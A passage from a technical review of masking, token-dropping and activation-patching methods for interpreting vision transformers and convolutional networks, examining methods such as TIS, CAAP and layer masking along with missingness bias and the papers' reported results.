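The proof is also limited by its assumptions. It covers a single attention head whose value matrix is the identity, with no residual connections or MLP, and it fails once residual connections are added. For example, if two tokens sit at +1 and −1 on a line and each attends only to itself, attention returns +1 and −1. The residual connection then adds the old values, which moves the tokens to +2 and −2, twice as far apart.

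Even where the theorem holds, it describes all tokens moving closer together, so it doesn't explain why the dog's tokens should separate from the cat's. The evidence for clustering is the measured rise in the silhouette score, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Extreme masks in video transformers

A video transformer works like an image transformer, except that each patch spans several frames. In *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, Römer and Dickscheid (2026) trained 12-layer models of two sizes. They trained some in the usual way, with one error signal passing through all the layers, and others in blocks of two or three layers, where each block had its own error signal.

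The researchers showed the models clips of moving stripes with all but one patch set to black. After each block, they averaged the patch tokens and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise properties such as the stripes' orientation. They then calculated the relative drop in accuracy (a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is a 25% drop). From the second block on, the drop was larger for the models trained in blocks, at both sizes. They also tested clips with different stripes on the left and right, leaving one patch visible on each side, but these results varied too much between runs to show a clear pattern.

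The models had the same encoder architecture and received the same masks, so the difference came from training. A curve of masking effects by layer is a property of a particular trained model, so it would be risky to use one curve to infer the depth at which vision transformers in general start to use an object.

Römer and Dickscheid also measured the average cosine similarity between patch tokens of the same clip, without any mask. In the smaller model, block training made the tokens more alike after the first block. In the larger model, similarity varied little with depth or the kind of training. The two trained versions of that model still lost different amounts of accuracy under masking, so token similarity is a poor substitute for an occlusion test.

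The stripes fill the frame, so every patch holds much the same evidence and there is no salient region to hide. That suits a test of how well a model performs with a single patch, but natural video is different. Römer and Dickscheid masked clips of human actions in the same way, but left out the results because accuracy was so low and variable for all models.

### What a masked patch comes to hold

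In most classifiers, it is unclear what a masked patch's token should contain. BEiT, however, is trained to predict the content of each masked patch by selecting an entry from a fixed codebook of visual patterns, so a researcher can read its prediction at a masked position after every layer.

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) masked the notch in 10,000 drawings of black darts, which are four-sided shapes with a notch in one side. The model could fill the notch in, turning the dart into a triangle, or leave it white. At each layer, they projected the masked tokens onto the codebook and subtracted the score for white patterns from the score for black ones.

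The median difference stayed near zero through almost the whole network. It shifted clearly towards the filled triangle only in the last layer, where it still varied widely between drawings. On its own, this curve suggests that the model's decision forms at the end of the network.

One attention head in the first layer already favoured the triangle slightly. When Arnold and Gröbner scaled that head's output to 0.3 of its normal strength, the model's predictions moved towards leaving the notch open. The first layer had therefore influenced the outcome, although the readout at the masked patches stayed close to zero for many layers afterwards. A readout first changes at the layer where it can detect the information, but the computation that produced that information may have begun much earlier.

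## Interventions at a chosen layer: masking tokens and replacing hidden states

A readout can miss the layer that matters, as it did with the first-layer attention head in Arnold and Gröbner's model. A more direct way to study a layer is to change its hidden states and observe how the prediction changes. In these experiments, the reading layer usually stays fixed at the final classifier while the masking layer varies.

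### Masking at layer 0 and at layer 8

Masking a patch at layer 0, the input, removes its content before it can spread to other tokens. By layer 8, other tokens may already hold some of that content, and attention has also brought content from other patches into the patch's own token.

Suppose a dog's ear in patch 33 adds 1.0 to the "dog" logit, and contributions are additive. By layer 8, other tokens hold 0.7 of this and only 0.3 still depends on token 33. Token 33 now also contains evidence from the eye and the nose, and removing the token would lose 0.4 of that evidence's contribution to the logit.

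| Token 33 removed | Fall in the "dog" logit |
|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1.0 |
| Before layer 8 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

The first number is what the ear's pixels contribute. The second is how much the model's score still depends on token 33 from layer 8 on, regardless of which patches the token's information came from. If the token had collected 0.9 from its neighbours instead of 0.4, removing it before layer 8 would lower the score by 1.2, which is more than the ear's pixels contribute.

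Masking at layer 0 is better for finding which part of the photograph the model uses, while masking at layer 8 is better for finding where the network stores information at that stage. A curve of the effect against the masking layer depends on both, and it can fall with depth just because other tokens have accumulated copies of the masked information.

### Dropping features inside DeiT-B and ViT-L

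Naseer and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind as an addition to PatchDrop. They left the images intact, set a random share of the features entering one block (another word for a layer) to zero, and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set:

| Block | DeiT-B, 25% | DeiT-B, 50% | DeiT-B, 75% | ViT-L, 25% | ViT-L, 50% | ViT-L, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 38.5 | 15.2 | 75.7 | 67.6 | 26.0 |
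| 3 | 48.5 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 74.7 | 66.9 | 28.9 |
| 5 | 54.7 | 40.7 | 14.1 | 73.3 | 60.6 | 29.7 |
| 7 | 55.4 | 43.9 | 24.1 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 53.4 |
| 9 | 50.5 | 28.4 | 18.2 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 42.6 |
| 11 | 62.0 | 35.1 | 10.9 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 29.0 |

Zeroing a quarter of the features in a single block left DeiT-B with an accuracy of 48% to 62%, while blacking out half of the input patches left it with 75.5%. Zeroing features inside the network is not equivalent to blacking out patches in the image, so this difference does not by itself show that the hidden features are much less redundant than the image.

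The table shows no steady trend in accuracy with depth. At 25% masking, DeiT-B was least accurate at block 3 and most accurate at block 11. At 75%, both models were most accurate at block 7, where ViT-L was about twice as accurate as at block 1. Naseer and colleagues take this as a sign that some blocks matter more than others, and ViT-L's small losses at 25% as a sign of redundancy in larger models. But block 11 is near the end of DeiT-B, which has 12 blocks, and less than halfway through ViT-L, which has 24, so each row compares the two models at different stages of processing.

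It is also unclear exactly what they zeroed. "Features" could mean whole tokens or single values within every token, and the class token may have been excluded. The results for DeiT-B at block 1 would fit zeroing whole tokens, with the class token included. If a random half of the tokens is zeroed, the class token is kept half the time. If the model always failed without it, and otherwise did as well as it does on a half-black image, accuracy would be 0.5 × 75.5% ≈ 38%, and the measured value is 38.5%. This may be a coincidence. ViT-L kept 67.6% accuracy under the same treatment, so if its class token was zeroed at block 1, the model can't have always failed without it.

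### Why zero is not a neutral hidden state

Each layer rescales its tokens before the attention step. For one token z, this rescaling is

$$\text{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own values, γ and β are learned vectors, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If z is all zeros, the fraction is zero and the result is β. The attention step then calculates a key and a value from β, and neither has to be zero. Every zeroed token therefore sends out the same message, and other tokens can attend to it. If a quarter of DeiT-B's patch tokens are zeroed, 49 identical tokens compete for attention with the 147 that remain.

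Zeroing single values has a different side effect, amplifying the values that remain. If a token's 768 values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, setting a quarter of them to zero lowers the variance to about 0.75. The rescaling then multiplies the remaining values by 1/√0.75 ≈ 1.15, an increase of about 15%.

Zero can also be a very unusual value. If one coordinate of a token lies between 4 and 6 for nearly every photograph, only its small variation within that range carries information about the particular image, and later layers were trained on values in that range. Setting the coordinate to 0 removes that information and also adds a large disturbance to the input of later layers.

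How much zeroing features reduces accuracy depends on the next computation. Naseer and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50. Zeroing 25% of the features at the first stage reduced accuracy to 0.14%, but accuracy was still 73.6% after zeroing 75% of them just before the network averages its features over the image. With three quarters of the values set to zero, each average shrinks to about a quarter of its former size. Because all the features shrink alike, the order of the classes hardly changes. Naseer and colleagues also suspect that the averaging explains the result, and they warn against comparing these figures with those for transformers.

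Instead of setting a token's hidden state to zero, a researcher can replace it with its average over many photographs at the same layer and position, which keeps the typical size and the position signal. This is usually a milder change than zeroing, although the average may not resemble any state the model produces. Dropping the token at layer 8 needs no replacement, but it shifts attention to the remaining tokens, as dropping at the input does. The researcher can also replace the state with one from a run on another image, which is called activation patching.

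### Masks that hidden states choose

Several attribution methods for vision transformers use hidden states without changing them. The states decide which patches to hide, and the hiding itself happens at the input. Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), the method that Englebert and colleagues developed, is the clearest example. For a model with 12 layers and 196 patches, it works as follows:

1. Run the intact image and store the patch tokens from every layer. Each patch then has 12 × 768 = 9,216 values.
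2. Treat each of the 9,216 channels as a small map of the image with 196 values. Use K-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors, to sort the maps into 1,024 groups, and average each group.
3. Turn each average into a mask by keeping the 98 patches with the highest values.
4. Drop the other 98 tokens after the model has added the position embeddings and before the first layer, then record the probability of the class.
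5. Give each patch the average probability over the masks that kept it.

In symbols, the score of patch i for class c is

$$\text{TIS}_{c,i}=\frac{\sum_j w_{j,c}M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

where M_ij is 1 if mask j keeps patch i, and w_{j,c} is the class probability under that mask. If three masks keep patch 33 and "dog" gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them, the patch scores 0.6. The division matters because the masks don't keep all patches equally often.

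This is the RISE average with better-chosen masks, and it shares the weakness that other patches kept by the same masks can raise a patch's score. The clusters may make this worse. If most masks that keep a certain patch of lawn also keep the dog beside it, the lawn scores almost as high as the dog.

The softmax can also make TIS maps misleading. For a photograph of a bird labelled "kite", the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, while the map for "kite" highlighted the background. Englebert and colleagues regard this as evidence that the maps are specific to a class. A simpler reading is that dropping the bird takes probability away from "bald eagle", and some of it goes to "kite" whether or not the background looks like a kite. When Englebert and colleagues removed the softmax, they could make the map highlight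 the target, but the maps became less specific to the class.

ViT-CX (2022) also derives its masks from the model's patch embeddings and clusters them to avoid running near-duplicates. According to Englebert and colleagues, it differs from TIS in two main ways. Its masks have continuous values, so a patch can be partly visible, and it applies them to the pixels, so the model receives an altered image with all its tokens present. ViT-CX then adds up the masks, weighted by their effect on the output, and corrects for how often they cover each pixel.

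TIS did better in a comparison on DeiT-Base with 5,000 ImageNet images. The measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score, for which higher is better:

| Fill used in the test | TIS | ViT-CX | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Black | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Blur | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

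Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, came last under three fills and first under the fourth. It also had the best deletion scores for every fill on ViT-Base. In a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird, 50 deletion steps using its map removed pixels all over the image but left the bird easy to recognise, while the same number using the TIS map covered the bird. Removing the scattered pixels lowered the class score faster. A map can thus get a low deletion score by finding pixels whose removal disrupts the model's prediction, even if those pixels don't show the object.

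TIS probably outperforms ViT-CX partly because it drops tokens, but the two methods also make their masks differently, so token dropping alone can't be credited with the advantage. Running the TIS masks once with dropped tokens and once with a fill would separate the effect of token dropping from that of the masks.

### Gates that read every layer

VISION DIFFMASK, the method by Nalmpantis and colleagues that learns its own fill, goes further and trains small networks to predict the mask. Each of these networks, called gates, reads the hidden states at one stage. A 12-layer model has 14 of them: one for the patch embeddings before the position embeddings are added, one for after, and one for each layer. The gate at layer ℓ calculates

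$$u^{(\ell)}=\alpha\cdot\text{MLP}\big([\bar h^{(0)};h^{(\ell)}]\big)+\beta$$

for every patch. Here h^(ℓ) is the patch's token at that layer and h̄^(0) is its embedding without the position, so each gate can compare what the patch looked like with what its token has become. The settings α and β fix how many patches an untrained gate network hides, about 30% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

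During training, each gate turns u into a random vote z^(ℓ) between 0 and 1. The votes come from a distribution that can produce exact zeros, because a softmax would never hide a patch completely. The final mask is the product of all 14 votes:

$$z=\prod_{\ell} z^{(\ell)}$$

The gate values are multiplied together, so a single zero hides the patch. If each of the 14 gates gives a patch a value of 0.95, the product is 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, so a patch stays clearly visible only if all the values are very close to 1. To keep the masked prediction close to the original, training limits the KL divergence between them, a measure of how different two probability distributions are.

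The gates read tokens at different layers, but the method masks patches in the input image, so it doesn't show at which layer a patch becomes dispensable. For example, the gate at layer 8 may mark a patch of lawn as superfluous because the patch's token at that layer reflects the dog next to it. The method then tests that decision on an image in which the lawn was missing from layer 0.

The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. When Nalmpantis and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked patches first, their method's area under the accuracy curve was 21.8, against 17.8 for the best rival (higher is better). When they removed the highest-ranked patches first, the area was 12.9, against 9.8 for the best rival (lower is better). They attribute the weaker second result to the sharp edges of their masks. The method marks a whole aeroplane as relevant but barely ranks the patches within it, so the first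 patches removed may be unimportant pieces of fuselage. It is better at finding a sufficient set of patches, which it is trained to do, than at ranking them.

### Copying hidden states between images

TIS, ViT-CX and VISION DIFFMASK all mask at layer 0. Activation patching instead replaces hidden states. The researcher runs the model on a source image and a target image, copies chosen activations from the first run into the second, and then completes the second run.

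The meaning of the result depends on the direction of copying. Copying hidden states from a blank image into the run on a dog photograph tests whether the replaced states are necessary for the prediction "dog", as deletion does at the input. Copying the dog's states into the run on a blank image tests whether they are sufficient for that prediction, as insertion does. If two tokens carry the same evidence, such as those for the dog's two eyes, each looks unnecessary in the first test and sufficient in the second.

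The effect of an edit may also fade in later layers. In a 2026 patching study of scene depth (how far away things in the scene are), an edit at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later, while an edit at layer 1 kept only 12%. These figures are for distance information and may not hold for object classes. But if early edits generally fade this fast, an intervention at one early layer could have little effect on the output even when the layer matters, because the next layer largely undoes the change. Patching the same tokens in several consecutive layers avoids this by reapplying the change at each layer.

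### Causal Attribution via Activation Patching

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, turn this kind of repeated patching into an attribution method, CAAP. The photograph x is the source, and a blank white image x₀ is the target. To score one patch:

1. Run the model on both images and store the hidden states at every layer.
2. Select the patch and its immediate neighbours, a block of 3 by 3 patches. Call this set S.
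3. From the first layer up to a cut-off layer, combine the two runs so that the nine tokens in S have their states from the photograph and all other patch tokens have theirs from the blank image.
4. Recompute the class token layer by layer as it attends to this mixture. After the cut-off, recompute the nine copied tokens as well.
5. Take the final probability of the class as the patch's score.

The combined states at layer ℓ are

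$$h_\ell(c^*)_S=h_\ell(x)_S,\qquad h_\ell(c^*)_{\neg S}=h_\ell(x_0)_{\neg S}$$

where c* is the patched run and ¬S stands for the patches outside the block. The default cut-off is two thirds of the network's depth, rounded up, which is layer 16 in a model with 24 layers and layer 8 in one with 12.

The patches outside the block keep their blank states to the end, so they take in no information from the copied tokens. That information can reach the class token only directly, or through other copied tokens after the cut-off. This isolates the copied tokens' effect better than pasting a piece of the photograph into a white image, where 187 white patches would also pick up information about the dog and pass it on.

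Scoring 196 patches takes 196 patched runs. To save time, Izadi and colleagues put one class token per patch into a single run and use an attention mask so that each attends only to its own mixture of states. They state that the scores are identical. However, the two descriptions don't quite match, because only the class tokens move through the remaining layers in the parallel version, whereas the step-by-step algorithm also updates the copied patch tokens after the cut-off. When reimplementing the method, it is worth checking that both versions agree.

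### The blank image and the 3 by 3 block

The choice of blank image made little difference, which is reassuring because white is arbitrary and unlike a typical photograph. Izadi and colleagues tried white, black, the mean colour, noise and blurred noise on four large models, and the resulting maps had similar insertion and deletion scores. The share of maps whose highest point fell on the object varied somewhat more.

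The size of the block mattered more. On all four models, copying a single token gave worse maps than copying any of the three larger neighbourhoods. Their explanation is that features spread to neighbouring tokens, so one token alone misses part of the evidence. The number of copied tokens could also matter. If the class token attended equally to all tokens, one copied token would receive about 0.5% of its attention and nine would receive 4.6%, giving the photograph a much better chance of affecting the result. Copying the patch together with eight tokens from random places would show how much of the gain comes from the number of tokens.

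The block also limits the map's resolution. The blocks for two patches side by side share six of their nine tokens, so the patches' scores will usually be similar. In a model with 16-pixel patches, each score describes a 48-by-48-pixel square, although the map shows it on a single patch.

### How far up to copy

To choose the cut-off, Izadi and colleagues copied the states in layer 1 only, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on up to layer 23 of 24. The maps were best at intermediate cut-offs in all four models.

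They explain the peak with attention patterns. In the early layers, patches attend more and more to other patches of the same object, so their tokens accumulate information about it. This preference is strongest around the middle of the network. Later, object patches attend more to the background, and the tokens no longer correspond to particular locations. The attention measurements fit the peak but don't test the explanation.

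The low scores at early cut-offs have a second possible cause. If copying stops after layer 2, the model recomputes the nine tokens with blank surroundings for the remaining 22 layers, which is close to pasting a small square of the photograph into a white image. A low score may then mean that the model can't build up a representation of a dog from those nine tokens alone, rather than that layer 2 holds no evidence of one.

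The sweep is cumulative, so it doesn't show which single layer matters. A cut-off of 16 works well, but it also copies layers 1 to 15, and copying layer 16 alone might give a different result. The scene-depth figures suggest that single-layer edits could have quite different effects at different depths.

Izadi and colleagues also made these choices on the same 500 images they used for the comparison with other methods, so the two-thirds rule, the 3 by 3 block and the white target are to some extent fitted to the test images. Using one fixed rule for four models leaves little room for overfitting, but making the choices on a separate set of images would have removed the doubt.

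### Where activation patching leads and where it does not

The main comparison uses the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points. This metric evaluates a method by masking pixels, so it is partly circular when the method itself works by removing or inserting patches.

| Model | CAAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 22.79 (ViT-CX) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 (Libra IxG+) |
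| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 28.51 (ViT-CX) |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 (Libra IxG+) |

Libra IxG+, a gradient method that corrects for the way transformers distort gradients, is ahead on DeiT3, a later version of DeiT. The second version of the paper, from May 2026, leaves the ViT-L/16 figures unchanged and adds RISE as a baseline. RISE does better than CAAP on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, scoring 23.13 against 20.33 on a ViT-B/16.

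The paper discusses TIS but doesn't include it in the comparison. The 0.42 that TIS reached on DeiT-Base can't be compared with these results, because the model, images and test details were different. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether copying hidden states gives better maps than dropping tokens at the input.

A second test, the pointing game, measures how often the highest point of the map falls inside the object's outline. CAAP scored 73.44% on ViT-L/16 and 82.81% on DeiT3, but only 41.41% on DINOv2-L. ViT-CX scored 45.31% on DINOv2-L, and the simplest method scored highest on that model, at 52.34%. It pastes the 3 by 3 square of the photograph into a blank image and reads the class score.

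These percentages correspond to 53, 58 and 67 hits out of 128 images, and the printed margins of error fit a sample of that size. A difference of five images is too small to rank CAAP below ViT-CX. Results on the smaller DINOv2 models don't establish a ranking either, since CAAP was ahead of ViT-CX on the Base model, at 57.03% against 51.56%, and slightly behind on the Small one. The gap of 14 images between CAAP and plain insertion is more noteworthy.

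### How much the hidden states add

Plain insertion is the most informative baseline, because it uses the same block and a blank image but leaves the hidden states alone. The difference between the two methods should show what the hidden states contribute. However, the printed results for plain insertion contradict each other. Subtracting its deletion score from its insertion score doesn't give the difference in the same table:

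| Model | CAAP | Plain insertion, as printed | Plain insertion, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 10.63 | 69.51 − 55.63 = 13.88 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 14.93 | 75.33 − 43.86 = 31.47 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 19.59 | 79.41 − 49.79 = 29.62 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 22.16 | 64.50 − 33.33 = 31.17 |

The rows for CAAP and for deleting the square from the input are consistent, so the error seems confined to the row for plain insertion. If plain insertion's separate insertion and deletion scores are right, CAAP leads it by 17 points on ViT-L/16, by 7 to 10 on CLIP and DINOv2, and by only 2 on DeiT3. Plain insertion would then beat the best established method on CLIP and DINOv2, and much of CAAP's success on those models would come from inserting a block of nine patches into a blank image, which needs no access to the network's internals. If the printed differences are right, using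 the hidden states adds between 11 and 27 points. CAAP is ahead on this measure either way, but the size of its lead, which is the main evidence for working inside the network, remains uncertain until someone reruns the baseline.

On four convolutional networks, CAAP, which copies hidden states, did only slightly better than deleting the square from the input. On ResNet-50, for example, CAAP scored 49.24 and deletion scored 47.45.

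### Credit for a place or for its pixels

The copied tokens come from a run on the complete photograph, so they already contain information from other patches. This is the method's main advantage, but it also means that a patch's score may not reflect what the patch itself shows. By layer 16, for example, nine tokens from the lawn may contain information about the dog. Copying them into a blank image could then produce the prediction "dog", and the map would highlight grass.

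Vilas and colleagues' readouts show that this can happen. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for more than half of the background tokens in intact images. Stopping at two thirds of the depth should reduce the problem, but mixing may start earlier. DINOv2-L may be an example. If some of its background tokens store information about the whole image, they would score highly under CAAP and reduce the method's pointing accuracy. Plain insertion would be unaffected, because it doesn't let those tokens collect information from the dog. The results fit this pattern, but they could have other causes.

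One can test for this by masking the dog in the source photograph and copying the lawn tokens again. If they still produce "dog", the evidence came from the lawn itself. If the score drops sharply, the tokens had been carrying information from the dog, and the map showed where the model stored that information at layer 16, which may be some distance from the pixels it came from.

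## Tests for artefacts: fill values, mask shapes and tokens used as workspace

Besides the lost content, the result of a masking experiment may depend on the black square that replaces a patch, the outline of the mask, or the loss of a token that the model was using for another purpose.

### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain and colleagues, who coined the term missingness bias, compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed 16 by 16 pixel patches in random order, most salient first or least salient first, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. Both models had trained with only random crops and flips as augmentation, so neither had seen images with pieces cut out or pasted in.

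One of their measures was the entropy of the predicted classes:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where p_c is the share of all images that the model assigns to class c. If the predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, H is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. If half of all images are called "crossword puzzle" and the rest are spread evenly, it drops to about 4.1. The measure doesn't require knowing the right answers. The images cover the classes about equally, so removing random patches should not favour any class.

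With half the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The entropy of its predictions fell steeply as more patches were masked, whether the order was salient first, non-salient first or random. The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly across classes. The ResNet was probably classifying the mask, since scattered black squares look a little like a crossword.

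Entropy is a poor measure of bias when almost every patch is removed. With no patches left, the model receives the same input for every image, so even a perfect model makes the same prediction each time and the entropy is zero. This is not a concern at 50% masking, because the transformer's results show that the visible half contains plenty of evidence.

Jain and colleagues also counted how often a model's top prediction changed. The ResNet's prediction changed quickly even when they removed the least salient patches first. This is strong evidence of bias, because the saliency ranking came from a ResNet-50 and should have identified the patches that matter least to such a network. The transformer's predictions stayed the same with large parts of the image missing.

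When a prediction did change, they measured how closely the new class was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions had little to do with the picture. In one example, it classified a masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the mask, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". But each model's average similarity includes only the predictions that changed, so the two averages cover different images. The transformer's changes may often have been between similar classes with nearly equal scores, such as two breeds of terrier, which would raise its average.

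Filling the patches with the mean colour or random colours gave similar results for the ResNet. Blurring them reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks and with irregular superpixels. It was weaker for very large squares, which fits the crossword explanation, since a few big squares don't look like a crossword.

The bias can lead to wrong conclusions about what a model relies on. In the test on photographs of people, hiding the person changed predictions for other objects more often in the ResNet than in the transformer. A researcher who tested only the ResNet might have concluded that it needs to see a person to recognise the dog beside them, when part of the effect came from the black box used to hide the person.

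### Black squares in a vision transformer

The main comparison changes both the model and the removal method, so it can't show which change reduces the bias. An appendix also tests a ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. On all three measures (entropy, changed predictions and WordNet similarity), this model showed much less bias than the ResNet, but more than the ViT-S with dropped tokens. The choice of model therefore explains a good part of the difference, though black squares still cause some bias in a transformer.

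This affects every vision transformer result obtained by setting pixels to zero, including the PatchDrop accuracies and the clusters of object tokens. The accuracies are probably somewhat lower than the models could achieve with the visible patches alone. The error may be smaller for DeiT than for this ViT-S, because DeiT's heavier augmentation makes it more tolerant of gaps.

The appendix is less reassuring about hidden activations, because all three measures depend only on the model's top prediction, which can stay the same while the tokens change a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues filled the background with noise instead of zeros, the masked tokens formed one cluster rather than two. Counting changed predictions would not have revealed this difference.

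### Is a shorter sequence any more natural?

Token dropping is open to the same objection as black squares. ViT-S was trained without dropped patches, so a sequence missing half of them also differs from its training data and could introduce its own bias.

Jain and colleagues partly addressed this by training new copies of both models with half the patches missing at random, blacked out for the ResNet and dropped for the transformer. If unfamiliarity with missing patches had caused the original models' errors, the new copies should cope much better. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions far more often than the original. The retrained transformer behaved almost exactly like the original, so unfamiliar gaps had apparently done it little harm.

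This experiment also measures only whether the top prediction changes. The predictions of two transformers could change equally often even if the gaps affect their layer 6 tokens quite differently. The result therefore supports token dropping for experiments on predictions, but doesn't show whether it is suitable for measuring distances between hidden states.

A study of medical images is less favourable to the method. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested ViT-B/16 on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. In one example, the model found the tumour in the intact scan but answered "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and the tumour was still visible. They measured the bias as a KL divergence between the class frequencies with and without masking:

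$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where p_c is the share of intact images assigned to class c and q_c is the share of masked images. If a model calls half of the intact scans "healthy" but 80% of the masked ones, the result is 0.19.

On one of the three image datasets, the bias was:

| Treatment | Bias |
|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.170 |
| Mean colour | 0.097 |
| Attention masking, following Jain and colleagues | 0.150 |
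| Black patches, with all logits divided by one constant | 0.165 |
| Black patches, with a trained correction of the logits | 0.009 |

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which class ranks first, so the gap between 0.170 and 0.165 probably comes from the random choice of masks. The improvement from attention masking is only a few times larger than that gap. Masking attention in every layer is equivalent to dropping tokens, so token dropping may not always remove the bias.

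But the measure counts every shift in class frequencies as bias. If random masks hide the tumour in a third of the scans, an accurate model should predict "healthy" more often, and its bias score would rise even though those predictions were reasonable given the visible patches. Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they left the central patches unmasked, where tumours are most likely to be. Some of the shift is therefore probably real bias, but the figures in the table don't separate it from the effect of hiding tumours.

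Their correction, called MCal, leaves the network alone and transforms its logits z:

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

Training fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the intact one. Because this works well, Sridhar and colleagues describe missingness bias as often a superficial artefact of the output. The fall from 0.170 to 0.009 is weak support by itself, because adding a constant to the "tumour" logit of every masked scan could restore the class frequencies whether or not a tumour is visible. The improvement in accuracy at every level of masking is better support. But correcting the logits can't change the hidden states, so it doesn't help a researcher who compares activations at earlier layers.

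### Attribution maps no better than random ones

LIME builds its maps from masked copies of an image, so a bias in the model's response to masks can end up in the maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps from 1,000 masked copies per image, using eight fill colours in turn. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they calculated the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of top-ranked patches. Two random sets of 20 out of 196 patches would share about two patches, a similarity of roughly 0.05.

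For ResNet-50, maps made with different fill colours agreed little more than random maps did, so the colour, which should not matter, largely determined which patches looked important. The transformer's maps were identical for all eight colours, but only because token dropping doesn't use a colour, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

When Jain and colleagues removed top-ranked patches from ViT-S's input, using the model's own attribution map to rank them changed the most predictions. On ResNet-50, the model's own map, the map of a copy trained from a different random start, the ViT-S map and a random ranking all changed predictions about equally fast. After retraining with black patches, the four rankings separated, and the ResNet's own map changed predictions fastest. A different method, which adjusts a mask for each image until the class score drops, also did no better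 than random on the standard ResNet.

This failure could have two causes. The maps may be poor because LIME made them with black squares, or they may be good but impossible to tell apart because blacking out any 20 patches disrupts the network. Retraining removes both problems at once. Separating them requires changing how the maps are made while keeping the test the same, as a study of a different masking method did.

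### Masking a convolutional network layer by layer

A convolutional network has no tokens to drop. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), developed a substitute called layer masking, which applies the mask again at every layer instead of painting over the image once. For each convolution:

1. Set the hidden area to zero, then fill a narrow margin inside it with averages of the neighbouring visible values, working inwards from the edge.
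2. Apply the layer's filters, which now see a gradual continuation at the edge of the mask.
3. Update the mask for the next layer, counting a position as visible if its filter covered at least one visible value.

Before the final classifier, the network averages its features over the visible positions only.

With this method, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of over 70% with half of the 16-pixel patches removed at random. Under PatchDrop's black squares, the figure was 0.1%. The test images may have been easier than the full validation set, since one of the reported averages over all levels of masking is 80.6%, about as high as the best-trained ResNet-50s reach on intact images. The comparison within the study avoids this problem. It gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of patches removed, where higher is better:

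| Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

The content removed is the same within each column. Under random masks, layer masking gives more than three times the area that black squares give, so the fill, rather than the missing content, caused much of the ResNet's collapse.

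The fill also changed whether random or salient masks did more damage. With black squares, random masks did more, which would suggest that salient patches matter less than average. With layer masking, salient masks did more, as expected. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze, while salient patches tend to form one connected region.

Random masks create much more border between visible and hidden areas than compact masks that hide the same number of patches. A random mask over half of the 196 patches has about 2,900 pixels of border on average, 13 times the 224 pixels for a mask over the left half of the image. For ResNet-50 under black fill, a random mask with the same number of patches is therefore not a fair baseline for a compact salient mask. DeiT-B did not show the reversal, since its accuracy was higher under random masks than under salient ones,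 but the extra border may still make its random baseline somewhat too low.

A variant of layer masking supports the idea that sharp edges are the main problem. The area, averaged over several kinds of region and all three orders, was 0.388 for black, 0.440 for grey and 0.560 for layer masking. With zeros in place of the gradual margin, layer masking reached only 0.450, so nearly all of its advantage over grey depends on the margin.

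The same study helps explain the failed LIME test. Balasubramanian and Feizi made LIME maps for ResNet-50 in three ways, then covered each map's top 20 patches in grey. Accuracy fell to 0.701 with maps made from black squares, 0.609 with maps made from grey squares and 0.334 with maps made by layer masking. The test was the same for all three, so the maps made from black squares were poor. Jain and colleagues' random map may have performed about as well as their other maps partly because those were hardly better than random.

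### What the outline gives away

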